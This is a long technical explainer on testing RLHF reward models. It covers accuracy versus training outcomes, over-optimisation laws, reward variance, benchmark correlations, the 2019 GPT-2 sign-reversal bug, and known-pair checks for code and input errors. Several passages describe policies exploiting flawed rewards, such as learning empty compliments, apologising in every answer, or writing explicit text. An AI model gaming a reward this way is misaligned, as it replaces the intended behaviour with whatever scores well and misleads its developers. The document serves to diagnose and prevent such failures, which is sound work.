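| Source of the test responses | Correlation, best-of-N | Correlation, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench's own mixture | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B (the policy's own model) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Building the test pairs from the policy's own responses made accuracy a slightly better predictor of results with PPO and a worse one with best-of-N. The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the chosen response ranked near the top by gold reward and the rejected one ranked in the middle. For best-of-N, it predicted results better when middling responses were paired with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively,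 so the policy ends up producing high-scoring responses, which the reward model has to rank correctly.

Matching the prompts helped with best-of-N, where accuracy on coding prompts was the best predictor of coding results (a correlation of 0.72). With PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts hardly predicted mathematics results (0.15). Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the overall correlations only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

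### What accuracy would mean if errors were only noise

Reward models of equal accuracy can make different kinds of error. In the mildest case, the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

s = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

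points of gold reward. Wen and colleagues worked out numerically how s relates to accuracy on random pairs. The relationship also has an exact form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π.

| Accuracy | Share of each extra point of proxy reward that is real |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If all errors were like this, a developer could judge a reward model almost entirely by its accuracy. A model with 75 percent accuracy would be half as useful as its scores suggested, but gold reward would keep rising no matter how hard the developer optimised against it.

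Real reward models don't follow this pattern reliably. When Wen and colleagues used the model trained on clean labels as the gold reward, gold reward hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stronger. When they used the model trained with 15 percent of labels flipped, gold reward fell noticeably for almost every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first comparison. Independent, normally distributed noise can't cause such a fall, so some of the errors must have been of another kind.

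### How a tiny error can ruin the result

Suppose a model gives a sound answer 50 percent of the time, a weak answer 49.9 percent of the time, and an empty compliment to the user 0.1 percent of the time. The reward model scores sound answers 1, weak answers 0 and empty compliments 2, although the compliments are the worst of the three. About 0.2 percent of random pairs include a compliment, so the reward model misorders only about that share of pairs.

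Under a KL penalty, compliments make up 0.4 percent of the optimal policy's answers at β = 1 and 98 percent at β = 0.1. They outnumber sound answers once β falls below about 0.16, because their one-point reward advantage then outweighs the fact that they were 500 times rarer to begin with.

This failure occurs when the bad responses are rare among the test pairs, the reward model overrates them, and optimisation is strong enough to reach them. Low error gives some protection when optimisation is weak, because best-of-N can raise the probability of any group of responses at most N-fold. Best-of-10 would therefore return a compliment at most 1 percent of the time. To guarantee the same limit for best-of-1,000, a developer would have to know that such responses make up no more than one in 100,000, which a test set with several percent of its labels wrong could not establish.

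*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy, can grow without limit while the share of misordered pairs shrinks to zero. The proof assigns the same top score to a small group of responses, so no algorithm can tell them apart, and then assigns all the true value to the part of the group that the algorithm picks least.

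For example, suppose the reward model gives the same top score to ten of 100,000 equally likely responses. An algorithm can divide its choices among those ten in any way, but it will pick at least one of them no more than 10 percent of the time. If that response is worth R and the other nine are worth nothing, the algorithm loses at least 90 percent of R, even though the reward model misorders only about 0.02 percent of pairs. R can be arbitrarily large, and a larger pool of responses makes the share of misordered pairs even smaller.

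This is a worst case, because the true reward in the proof is chosen based on what the algorithm does. The result rules out a guarantee based on pairwise accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward models behave this way.

The starting model also has to be reasonably likely to produce good responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower limit on regret for a given average reward error. The limit depends on coverage, which measures how much more often the ideal policy gives its answers than the starting model does, so a high number means the starting model rarely gives those answers. If the ideal policy always gives an answer that the starting model gives 2 percent of the time, coverage is 1/0.02, or 50.

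A KL penalty doesn't always prevent the damage either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is independent of utility and light-tailed, meaning very large errors are sufficiently rare, the optimal policy under a KL penalty still gains true utility. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that very large errors are less rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in utility.

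This happens because the KL penalty increases only slightly when a small amount of probability shifts to a very rare response. Suppose a response has a probability of one in 500 million and a mistaken score of 2,000. Raising its probability to 1 percent adds 20 points to the average reward but only about 0.14 to the KL divergence. The other 99 percent of responses stay the same, so the policy has learned nothing useful despite the higher measured reward.

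### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its score as the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its choices, then optimised policies against each proxy. As optimisation continued, proxy reward kept climbing, while gold reward rose at first and later fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

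They described the gold reward with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly further optimization reverses it. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, and gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 responses. By N = 60,000, the gain has fallen to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

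In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold reward followed the same curve and stopped sooner, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the same rise and fall occurs with high probability outside language models, across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. Larger reward models and more data reduce the effect, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that scaling up isn't always feasible, because reward models usually start from extensively pretrained language models.

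Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimisation can't help and may do harm. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

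The experiments tested the part of the formula that concerns data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward when labels were noiseless, and about 95 to 96 percent when noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, not full policy training.

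Over-optimisation can come from a very simple preference. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If few test responses apologise, such a preference may barely lower held-out accuracy, but a policy trained with the reward model can learn to apologise in every answer.

### Perfect order, slow training

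A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. Razin and colleagues trace this to low reward variance, which means that the reward model's scores for the policy's own responses to a prompt differ little. Suppose the policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, where C is the best answer and A is the worst.

| | A | B | C | Pairs ordered correctly | Average score | Reward variance |
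| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.506 | 0.00004 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2 of 3 | 0.430 | 0.056 |

In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each step changes an answer's logit (the number that sets its probability) in proportion to p × (score − average score), where p is the answer's current probability. For C, this is 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.0014 with reward model 1 and 0.1 × 0.57 = 0.057 with reward model 2. Reward model 2 is less accurate, but it initially raises the logit of C, the best answer, about 40 times as fast.

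Razin and colleagues prove that as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. In this example, the variances differ by a factor of about 1,300, so the guaranteed minimum times differ by a factor of about 11. Multiplying every score by a constant would help reward model 1, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling over a general dataset doesn't help if the reward model uses most of its range to separate prose from gibberish and gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes.

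In the main experiment, a Pythia-2.8B policy was trained with several reward models and a simulated gold reward. One reward model ranked everything perfectly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. It raised gold reward much more slowly than reward models with 59 to 66 percent accuracy on the policy's responses and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but to raise gold reward slowly, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

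Low variance mainly slows training, whereas inaccuracy can train the model toward the wrong behavior. Razin and colleagues found that a public reward model with the highest variance raised proxy reward the most but, because it was inaccurate, did not raise gold reward the most. They also note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the responses. GRPO's rescaling would also remove most of the difference in scale between the two models in the table.

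The same experiment gives the best argument for measuring accuracy on the policy's own outputs. A reward model trained only on other models' responses scored 76 percent on pairs of that kind but 59 percent on pairs from the policy. One trained only on the policy's responses scored 63 percent on other models' pairs and 66 percent on the policy's. A test on other models' responses would therefore have favoured the first reward model, although it was worse at judging the responses it would have to score in training. Reward models like the first trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses, but their reward models differed only in label noise, while Razin and colleagues varied where the training responses came from. A team using a public reward model is closer to the situation Razin and colleagues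 studied.

### Benchmarks compared with trained models

Many developers choose a public reward model by its benchmark score, so researchers have checked whether those scores predict the results of training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine well-known reward models choose between responses written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' responses.

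Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the untrained original, though within the margin of error. The model trained with the 340-billion-parameter reward model scored lowest. Of the measures Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures of whether a reward model ranked whole language models correctly barely predicted the votes, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

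With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also chose this correlation from many combinations of measure and topic, which tends to inflate the best figure. It is still useful to know that giving more weight to a reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

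Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Most questions have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. They sampled from a fairly weak model, because stronger models produced too many correct responses for the choice among them to matter.

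PPO gave a different picture. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on their tests before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine from the policy's own model family, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three trained on flipped preference data | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
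| Three built on a different instruction-tuned model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6, 66.7 | 58.5, 57.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also outperformed the other 16 in best-of-N sampling, but PPO training with it barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

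These results also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models a study includes. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the published scores, is 0.88 for the twelve reward models in the table's first two rows but about −0.25 for the nine in the first row. The benchmark separates broken reward models from working ones but can't rank the working ones.

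Benchmarks for narrower purposes may be worse at predicting how the trained model will behave. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. These are higher than the correlations for the two older benchmarks in the comparison, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, but they are still too low to rely on when choosing a reward model.

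### When accuracy is worth measuring

Accuracy is still worth measuring because the test is quick. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to run their benchmark on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, while each PPO run took two days on 16 graphics processors. A team can therefore repeat the test after every change to the data or code.

Held-out accuracy also catches gross failures. The reward model that scored 6.1 percent was far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests a reversal, and PPO with it cut the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Eight minutes of testing would have prevented that run. Among working reward models, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that those with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or amount of training data.

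Held-out accuracy is more informative when the test resembles the planned training. A developer can take the training prompts, sample several responses from the policy that will be trained, and have trusted labellers compare them. The sample should include pairs of good responses as well as pairs with an obvious difference in quality, particularly before PPO. Frick and colleagues' result supports reporting accuracy in the weakest category alongside the average. The developer can also calculate reward variance from the scores already collected, then use best-of-N sampling as a low-compute trial of stronger optimisation.

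Even a well-matched test can miss some kinds of defects. It will detect an unintended feature only if there are enough pairs in which that feature favors the worse response, and it will detect an unintended value only if the prompts bring it up. It can't detect wrong weighting if it tests the reward model alone. Scoring the test pairs with the complete training reward, including every bonus and penalty, would expose a weighting error that changes the order of those pairs.

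## Can pairs with known answers catch a reversed or misordered reward?

In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. They told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and not to choose it even if it was cheerful. Then a reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues report that the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the original passage.

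### Why the model stayed fluent

Training was supposed to maximise r − β·log(π/ρ), the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Each of the two terms can have the right or the wrong sign:

| What training maximises | What the model learns to write |
| --- | --- |
| r − β·log(π/ρ) | Natural text with high scores (intended) |
| −r + β·log(π/ρ) | Gibberish (whole sum reversed) |
| r + β·log(π/ρ) | Gibberish (only the KL penalty reversed) |
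| −r − β·log(π/ρ) | Natural text with low scores (the 2019 bug) |

Reversing the whole sum produces gibberish because the model then earns reward for drifting away from natural text. Continuations in this task had 24 tokens, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the project, gives 0.15 as the starting value of β. Suppose the starting model assigns ordinary text a log-probability of about −4 per token and random tokens about −11. A policy that always wrote one random string would then earn about 25 points more (0.15 × 24 × 7) than one that always wrote one ordinary sentence. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the scores would hardly matter next to a 25-point bonus.

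The 2019 bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, yet the model was still pulled towards natural text. OpenAI hasn't published the faulty code, but *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script written mainly by Jai, gives a plausible reconstruction. In it, the code used one inverted variable in both the KL term and the total, so the sign of the KL term flipped twice and came out right, while the sign of r flipped only once.

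If the sign of r is reversed but the KL penalty is not, the optimal policy weights each continuation's starting probability by e^(−r/β). Suppose half of the starting model's continuations are happy and score 1, nearly all the rest are sad and score −1, and one in 100,000 is explicit and scores −3. At β = 0.15, explicit text makes up about 92 percent of the optimal policy's output. The labellers' firm rule against explicit text had given it the lowest score of any fluent text, so reversing the sign made it the most rewarded.

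In newer code, a single mistake can train a model to write fluent text that its makers wanted to avoid. Lambert's *Lecture 4* explains that PPO code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO code puts it in a separate term of the loss. Reversing the reward in GRPO code therefore leaves the KL penalty unchanged, and the penalty keeps the text fluent.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests letting any labeller stop training, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt the production line. That would have limited the damage, but only after a labeller had seen the model produce explicit text. A few test pairs could have exposed the reversal before training began.

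### Testing the number that training uses

A known pair is one written or chosen so that the right order is beyond dispute. For the 2019 task, it might be a cheerful and a grim continuation of the same passage. The reward model would probably have ordered such pairs correctly, because the fault seems to have been in the code that used its scores. If so, testing the reward model alone, with either known or held-out pairs, would not have revealed the fault.

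The score goes through several more steps before it reaches the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model). According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's code multiplied the score by one constant and added another, so that scores for the starting model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It replaced the score with −1 if the continuation had no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Then it applied the KL penalty to each token and divided the rewards by their standard deviation. A mistake at any of these steps can change which of two responses ranks higher.

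Sign errors are easy to make, even when explaining code. Hugging Face's article describes adding the KL term, β times the log-ratio, to the score, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' formula subtracts it. The error is probably only in the text, since the reproduction closely matches OpenAI's learning curves. But a developer who wrote new code from that description would reward the model for moving away from the reference model.

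The developer should therefore run both responses through the actual training code and compare the final numbers. In PPO code, this means summing each response's token rewards just before the code estimates how much better than expected each token was. In GRPO code, the two responses can form their own group. GRPO's rescaling then gives the higher-scoring response +1 and the other −1, so a reversal is obvious whatever the size of the original scores.

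The KL penalty needs a separate test because a wrong sign has no effect before the first update, when the policy and the starting model are identical and their log-ratio is zero. The test can use an example from Hugging Face's article, in which one update changes the log-probabilities of a response's three tokens by −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, a total of 0.261, and the reward model's score is 0.4. With β = 0.15, the total reward should be 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.261, or about 0.36. If the code returns 0.44, the penalty's sign is wrong.

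Leaving out the minus sign in the loss would reverse training even with a correct reward. The optimiser minimises the loss, so the formulas Lambert lists for REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO begin with a minus sign. To test this sign as well as the reward, a developer can make one small update on a known pair, with the KL penalty switched off, and check that the better response has become more probable relative to the worse one.

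### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose the test has 20 known pairs and a pass mark of 15, and the errors on different pairs are independent. The binomial distribution gives the chance of passing:

| Chance of ordering each pair correctly | Chance of getting at least 15 of 20 right |
| --- | --- |
| 90% (sound) | 98.9% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 50% (random scores) | 2.1% |
| 10% (sound but reversed) | about 1 in 100 billion |

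A sound reward fails about 1 percent of the time, a random one passes about 2 percent of the time, and a reversed one practically never passes. A failing score of 5 or lower suggests a reversal, because a sound reward with its sign flipped scores that low 99 percent of the time and a random one only 2 percent of the time. A score from 6 to 14 suggests another problem, such as a scorer that receives the wrong text. Ties need a separate count, because a broken scorer that gives every response the same number gets no pairs right and would otherwise look reversed.

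If a reversal were the only concern, five pairs would be enough. A sound reward gets at least three of them right 99 percent of the time, and a reversed one does so less than 1 percent of the time. The other fifteen help distinguish a sound reward from a random one.

The table also shows why the pairs have to be easy. A reward model that orders 70 percent of ordinary preference pairs correctly may be usable, but it would fail this test more than half the time if the test pairs were as hard as those. The independence assumption matters too. If the better response is longer in all 20 pairs, a reward that measures only length scores 20 out of 20. Making the better response shorter in half of the pairs lowers that score to 10.

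Known pairs have an advantage over held-out pairs because their order doesn't come from the dataset's labels. If a swapped column reversed the training and test labels together, held-out accuracy would not change, but the reward model would fail on the known pairs.

### Ordering checks on hand-written rewards

Developers can apply the same idea to hand-written reward formulas. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight sanity checks for such rewards and applied them to 19 published projects that trained simulated cars, ten of which they studied closely. They treated a failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward and a failure on any of the others as a warning.

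| What the check looks for | What Knox and colleagues found, or their example |
| --- | --- |
| Reward for a way of behaving instead of an outcome, without a guarantee that this is safe | 13 of 19 projects rewarded ways of behaving, such as staying near the lane's centre |
| An order that contradicts what people agree on | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver causes |
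| Loopholes that a trained policy exploits | No blatant cases, but one car kept returning to the track's centre when another line was better |
| Missing outcomes | Example: ignoring passengers' comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | Example: penalising both collisions and repair costs |
| Adjusting the reward until the trained policy looks good | All 8 projects whose authors described their process |
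| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

For the ordering check, Knox and colleagues compared two trips that everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. They could calculate each trip's total reward for nine of the ten reward functions, and the trip that crashed had the higher total in seven of those nine.

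Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres of progress and loses 10 points for a crash. On a 5-kilometre trip, this reward ranks crashing halfway (25 − 10 = 15 points) above staying parked (0 points). Both terms have the right sign and seem reasonable on their own, so a developer could easily miss the fault without doing the sum.

If the reward is a formula, one wrong pair is enough to prove a fault, because the formula is supposed to express exactly what its designers wanted, and no sensible designer wants the crash. A learned reward model needs a pass mark because it will get some pairs wrong even when it works as intended.

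Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no other framework for validating driving rewards in the literature. They object that people have to carry out the eight checks by hand, which is an impractical way to find loopholes in a task as complex as driving. This objection applies much less to the ordering check, which needs only two trips and some addition.

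Some of the other checks also apply to language models. The *DEEPRUBRIC* reward, for instance, includes a bonus for using search, which is a behavior rather than an outcome. Under Knox and colleagues' first check, its designers would need to show that this bonus can't make a worse report score higher than a better one.

### What edited summaries revealed

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from a later OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, describes an early test of learned reward models on constructed pairs. Labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries. Two reward models, and other people who didn't know which version was edited, then compared each edited summary with the original. The people preferred the edited version 84.1 percent of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model 82.8 percent, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 79.4 percent.

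Some of the edits changed only a word or two. In one summary, a labeller corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her", and the reward rose by 0.64. In another, a labeller correctly changed the text to say that the writer had lost a good phone rather than a good friend, but the reward fell by 0.64.

The average does not show the larger reward model's preference for longer summaries. When the improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4 percent of the time, but the model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the two rates were almost the same (89.2 and 88.6 percent, from an appendix whose figures differ slightly from those in the main text).

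The researchers also built pairs mechanically. These are some of the results:

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B model prefers the better one | 6.7B model prefers the better one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post's own title | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
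| Post's own title | Same title, written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The last pair comes from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model preferred the summary with the pointless question about two-thirds of the time, perhaps because posts on other forums often do ask for advice. The larger model mostly avoided that mistake, but it was much worse at penalising a repeated title. A developer who switched to the larger model for its higher overall accuracy would have removed one defect but introduced another.

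### Building graded sets

These results suggest building known pairs at three levels of difficulty. An obvious pair might combine a good answer with an answer to a different question. A moderate pair could combine a good response with a copy that contains one serious error, such as reversing two people's roles. For a subtle pair, someone can slightly improve an existing response, as the labellers did with the summaries, and pair it with the original.

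Developers should base the levels on measurements, because their own sense of difficulty can be misleading. The two reward models scored the original sentence order higher than the shuffled order only 68 and 76 percent of the time, though a person might expect this to be an easy case. The human evaluators preferred the edited summaries only 84 percent of the time, so developers also need to use people's answers to find and remove disputed pairs before treating the rest as having known answers.

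Each level needs its own pass mark, set before the test. If a sound reward model gets 97 percent of obvious pairs right, it will miss a mark of 18 out of 20 only about 2 percent of the time, and random scores will pass about once in 5,000 attempts. A mark of 15 out of 20 would be too strict for the unfiltered edited summaries, because even a reward model as reliable as the human evaluators would miss it about 9 percent of the time. Subtle pairs are more useful for comparing reward models, but this requires many more pairs. Detecting a difference between 84 and 76 percent accuracy takes about 390 pairs per model, by the same calculation as for held-out accuracy.

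The pattern of failures helps locate the fault. A reward that fails on obvious pairs probably has a reversed sign or a broken input. If it passes on obvious pairs and fails on moderate ones, the code probably works, but the reward model may be too weak or may have learned from bad labels.

A reward with several components needs a separate set of pairs for each one, because a large component can hide a reversed small one. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric a weight of 0.5 and the use of search a weight of 0.1. Suppose the better of two reports scores 0.4 higher on the rubric, only that report uses search, and the two are otherwise equal. Its reward should be higher by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the search term is reversed, its reward is still higher by 0.1, so this pair doesn't catch the error. A pair that differs only in the use of search would catch it, because the report without search would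 get a reward 0.1 higher.

Developers also have to test the reward's components against each other. They write pairs in which one response is better on one component and worse on another, and agree which response should score higher before they see any scores. For example, a pair with a blunt correct answer and a polite wrong one would catch swapped weights for correctness and courtesy.

Once the pairs exist, testing a reward model on them takes very little computing time, so the test can run automatically after every code change. A code reorganisation that nobody expected to affect the reward introduced the 2019 bug, and people are least likely to run a test by hand after that kind of change. The pairs have to stay out of the training data, because a reward model that has learned their answers can pass without having learned anything general.

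### What a passing score leaves open

A reversal of the whole reward affects every topic, so people can write pairs that catch it without predicting how the model will misbehave. Pairs of happy and sad continuations would have exposed the 2019 bug even if nobody had thought of explicit text. But the test finds an error confined to one topic or one kind of response only if some of the pairs cover it. A perfect score on 20 pairs is compatible with an error rate of up to 14 percent on pairs of the same kind (at 95 percent confidence), and it provides no evidence about other kinds.

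The order can also be right when the scale is wrong. Multiplying every score by ten keeps all the pairs in order but makes the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. This has the same effect as cutting β from 1 to 0.1, which let the gushing answer displace the plain one in the earlier example. GRPO's rescaling removes this problem when the KL penalty is a separate term, but it doesn't correct the size of one reward component relative to another.

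Knox and colleagues test the scale by asking how much risk a reward accepts. In the invented driving example, raising the crash penalty from 10 to 30 corrects the order, because a crash halfway now earns −5, staying parked earns 0 and a completed trip earns 50. Driving is then worthwhile whenever its average reward is above zero. If p is the chance of completing the trip, the break-even point is

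50p − 5(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/11.

The reward would therefore favour driving even if ten of every eleven trips ended in a crash, which is about one crash every 3 kilometres. For the reward to favour driving only when there are at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be 1,000,000.

Both published rewards that passed the ordering check failed this one. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A very large crash penalty might teach an unskilled car never to move, but Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

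The same calculation works for a grader that scores answers to factual questions. Suppose it gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The order is sensible and the grader ranks every known pair correctly, but guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the model has more than a 10 percent chance of being right. With scores of 1, 0 and −3, the order is the same, but guessing scores higher on average only when that chance is above 75 percent.

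## Is the reward computed from the right text?

A reward can pass every test on known pairs and still be wrong in training, because training may use different code to prepare the scorer's input. That code takes the prompt, the response and sometimes other fields from the record of an episode (one attempt at a task), joins them into a string, splits it into tokens and passes those to the scorer. A mistake in any of these steps gives the scorer the wrong text.

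### How the input goes wrong

Suppose a user asks "What is 6 × 7?" and the policy answers "It is 42." The input to a typical reward model should contain, in order, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer, and an end-of-text token. The program reads the score at that last token.

| Fault | What the scorer receives | Effect on the score |
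| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing prompt | "It is 42." | The score can't depend on whether the answer fits the question |
| Extra field | The question, the policy's private notes ("probably 42, not going to check") and the answer | Candid notes can lower the score of a right answer |
| Wrong chat template | The right words, with plain labels such as "Human:" instead of the markers | The format is unfamiliar, so the score shifts unpredictably |
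| Truncation | The question and "It is" | The score ignores the answer, and the end token may be missing |
| Wrong end position | The full text, but the program reads the score at another token | The number comes from a position that never had to carry a score |
| Wrong model version | The full text, but the program loads older weights | The scale and some of the orderings differ |

Padding makes the end position easy to get wrong. Programs score texts in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. In many models the padding token is also the end token, so the program has to work out which copy marks the real end. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a public reward model, built on Mistral-7B, for which the end token was sometimes missing. With truncation switched on, the tokeniser (the code that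 splits text into tokens) cut off the last tokens of long texts and added no end token, although the developers had switched on the setting that should add one. As a result, two of the five sequences in the article's example stopped mid-text, with no end token at which to read the score.

Many public reward models also output more than one number. Some score several qualities separately, while others need custom code to select the right output. A developer who assumes the first number is the reward may be training on something else.

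### One reward model, several accuracies

The Interconnects investigation began when a user noticed that a reward model's accuracy depended on the batch size, which should make no difference to any score. On a set of UltraFeedback pairs, a Beaver-7B model scored 42.9 percent with one text per batch, 47.6 percent with two and 48.0 percent with three. (This version of Beaver predicts cost, so a higher score means more harmful text, and an accuracy near 50 percent on general pairs isn't a fault in itself.)

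Interconnects then tested several models on 985 pairs. The fixes in the table are switching off truncation and putting the padding on the left.

| Reward model | Accuracy, batch of 1 | Batch of 5 | Batch of 20 | Average score of chosen responses, batch of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A strong model with a correct implementation | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 4.25 |
| An older OpenAssistant model | 59.0% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 1.05 |
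| Beaver, right chat template | 45.2% | 45.6% | 46.1% | 3.61 |
| Beaver, wrong chat template | 46.6% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 2.68 |
| Beaver, wrong chat template, without the fixes | 43.1% | 47.7% | not given | 2.64 |

In the last row, going from one text per batch to five turned a net 45 pairs from wrong to right, yet the average scores moved by less than 0.001. Ties plausibly explain this. A pair with equal scores counts as wrong, and a tiny rounding difference is enough to break the tie, which makes about half of the tied pairs right.

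The wrong chat template lowered the average score by 0.93 but raised accuracy by no more than 1.4 points, so held-out accuracy would not have revealed the mistake. The average score would have, because the drop was far larger than the change of about 0.01 caused by batch size.

The table doesn't support Interconnects' suggestion that models with larger reward margins are less sensitive to this kind of noise. The strong model had an average margin of 2.64 and its accuracy varied by 1.1 points, while the OpenAssistant model had a margin of 0.82 and varied by 1.0. The article's other conclusion, that an error of 1 to 3 percent is unavoidable in most accuracy figures, fits the data better. Rounding causes part of this error, and calculating with more digits reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

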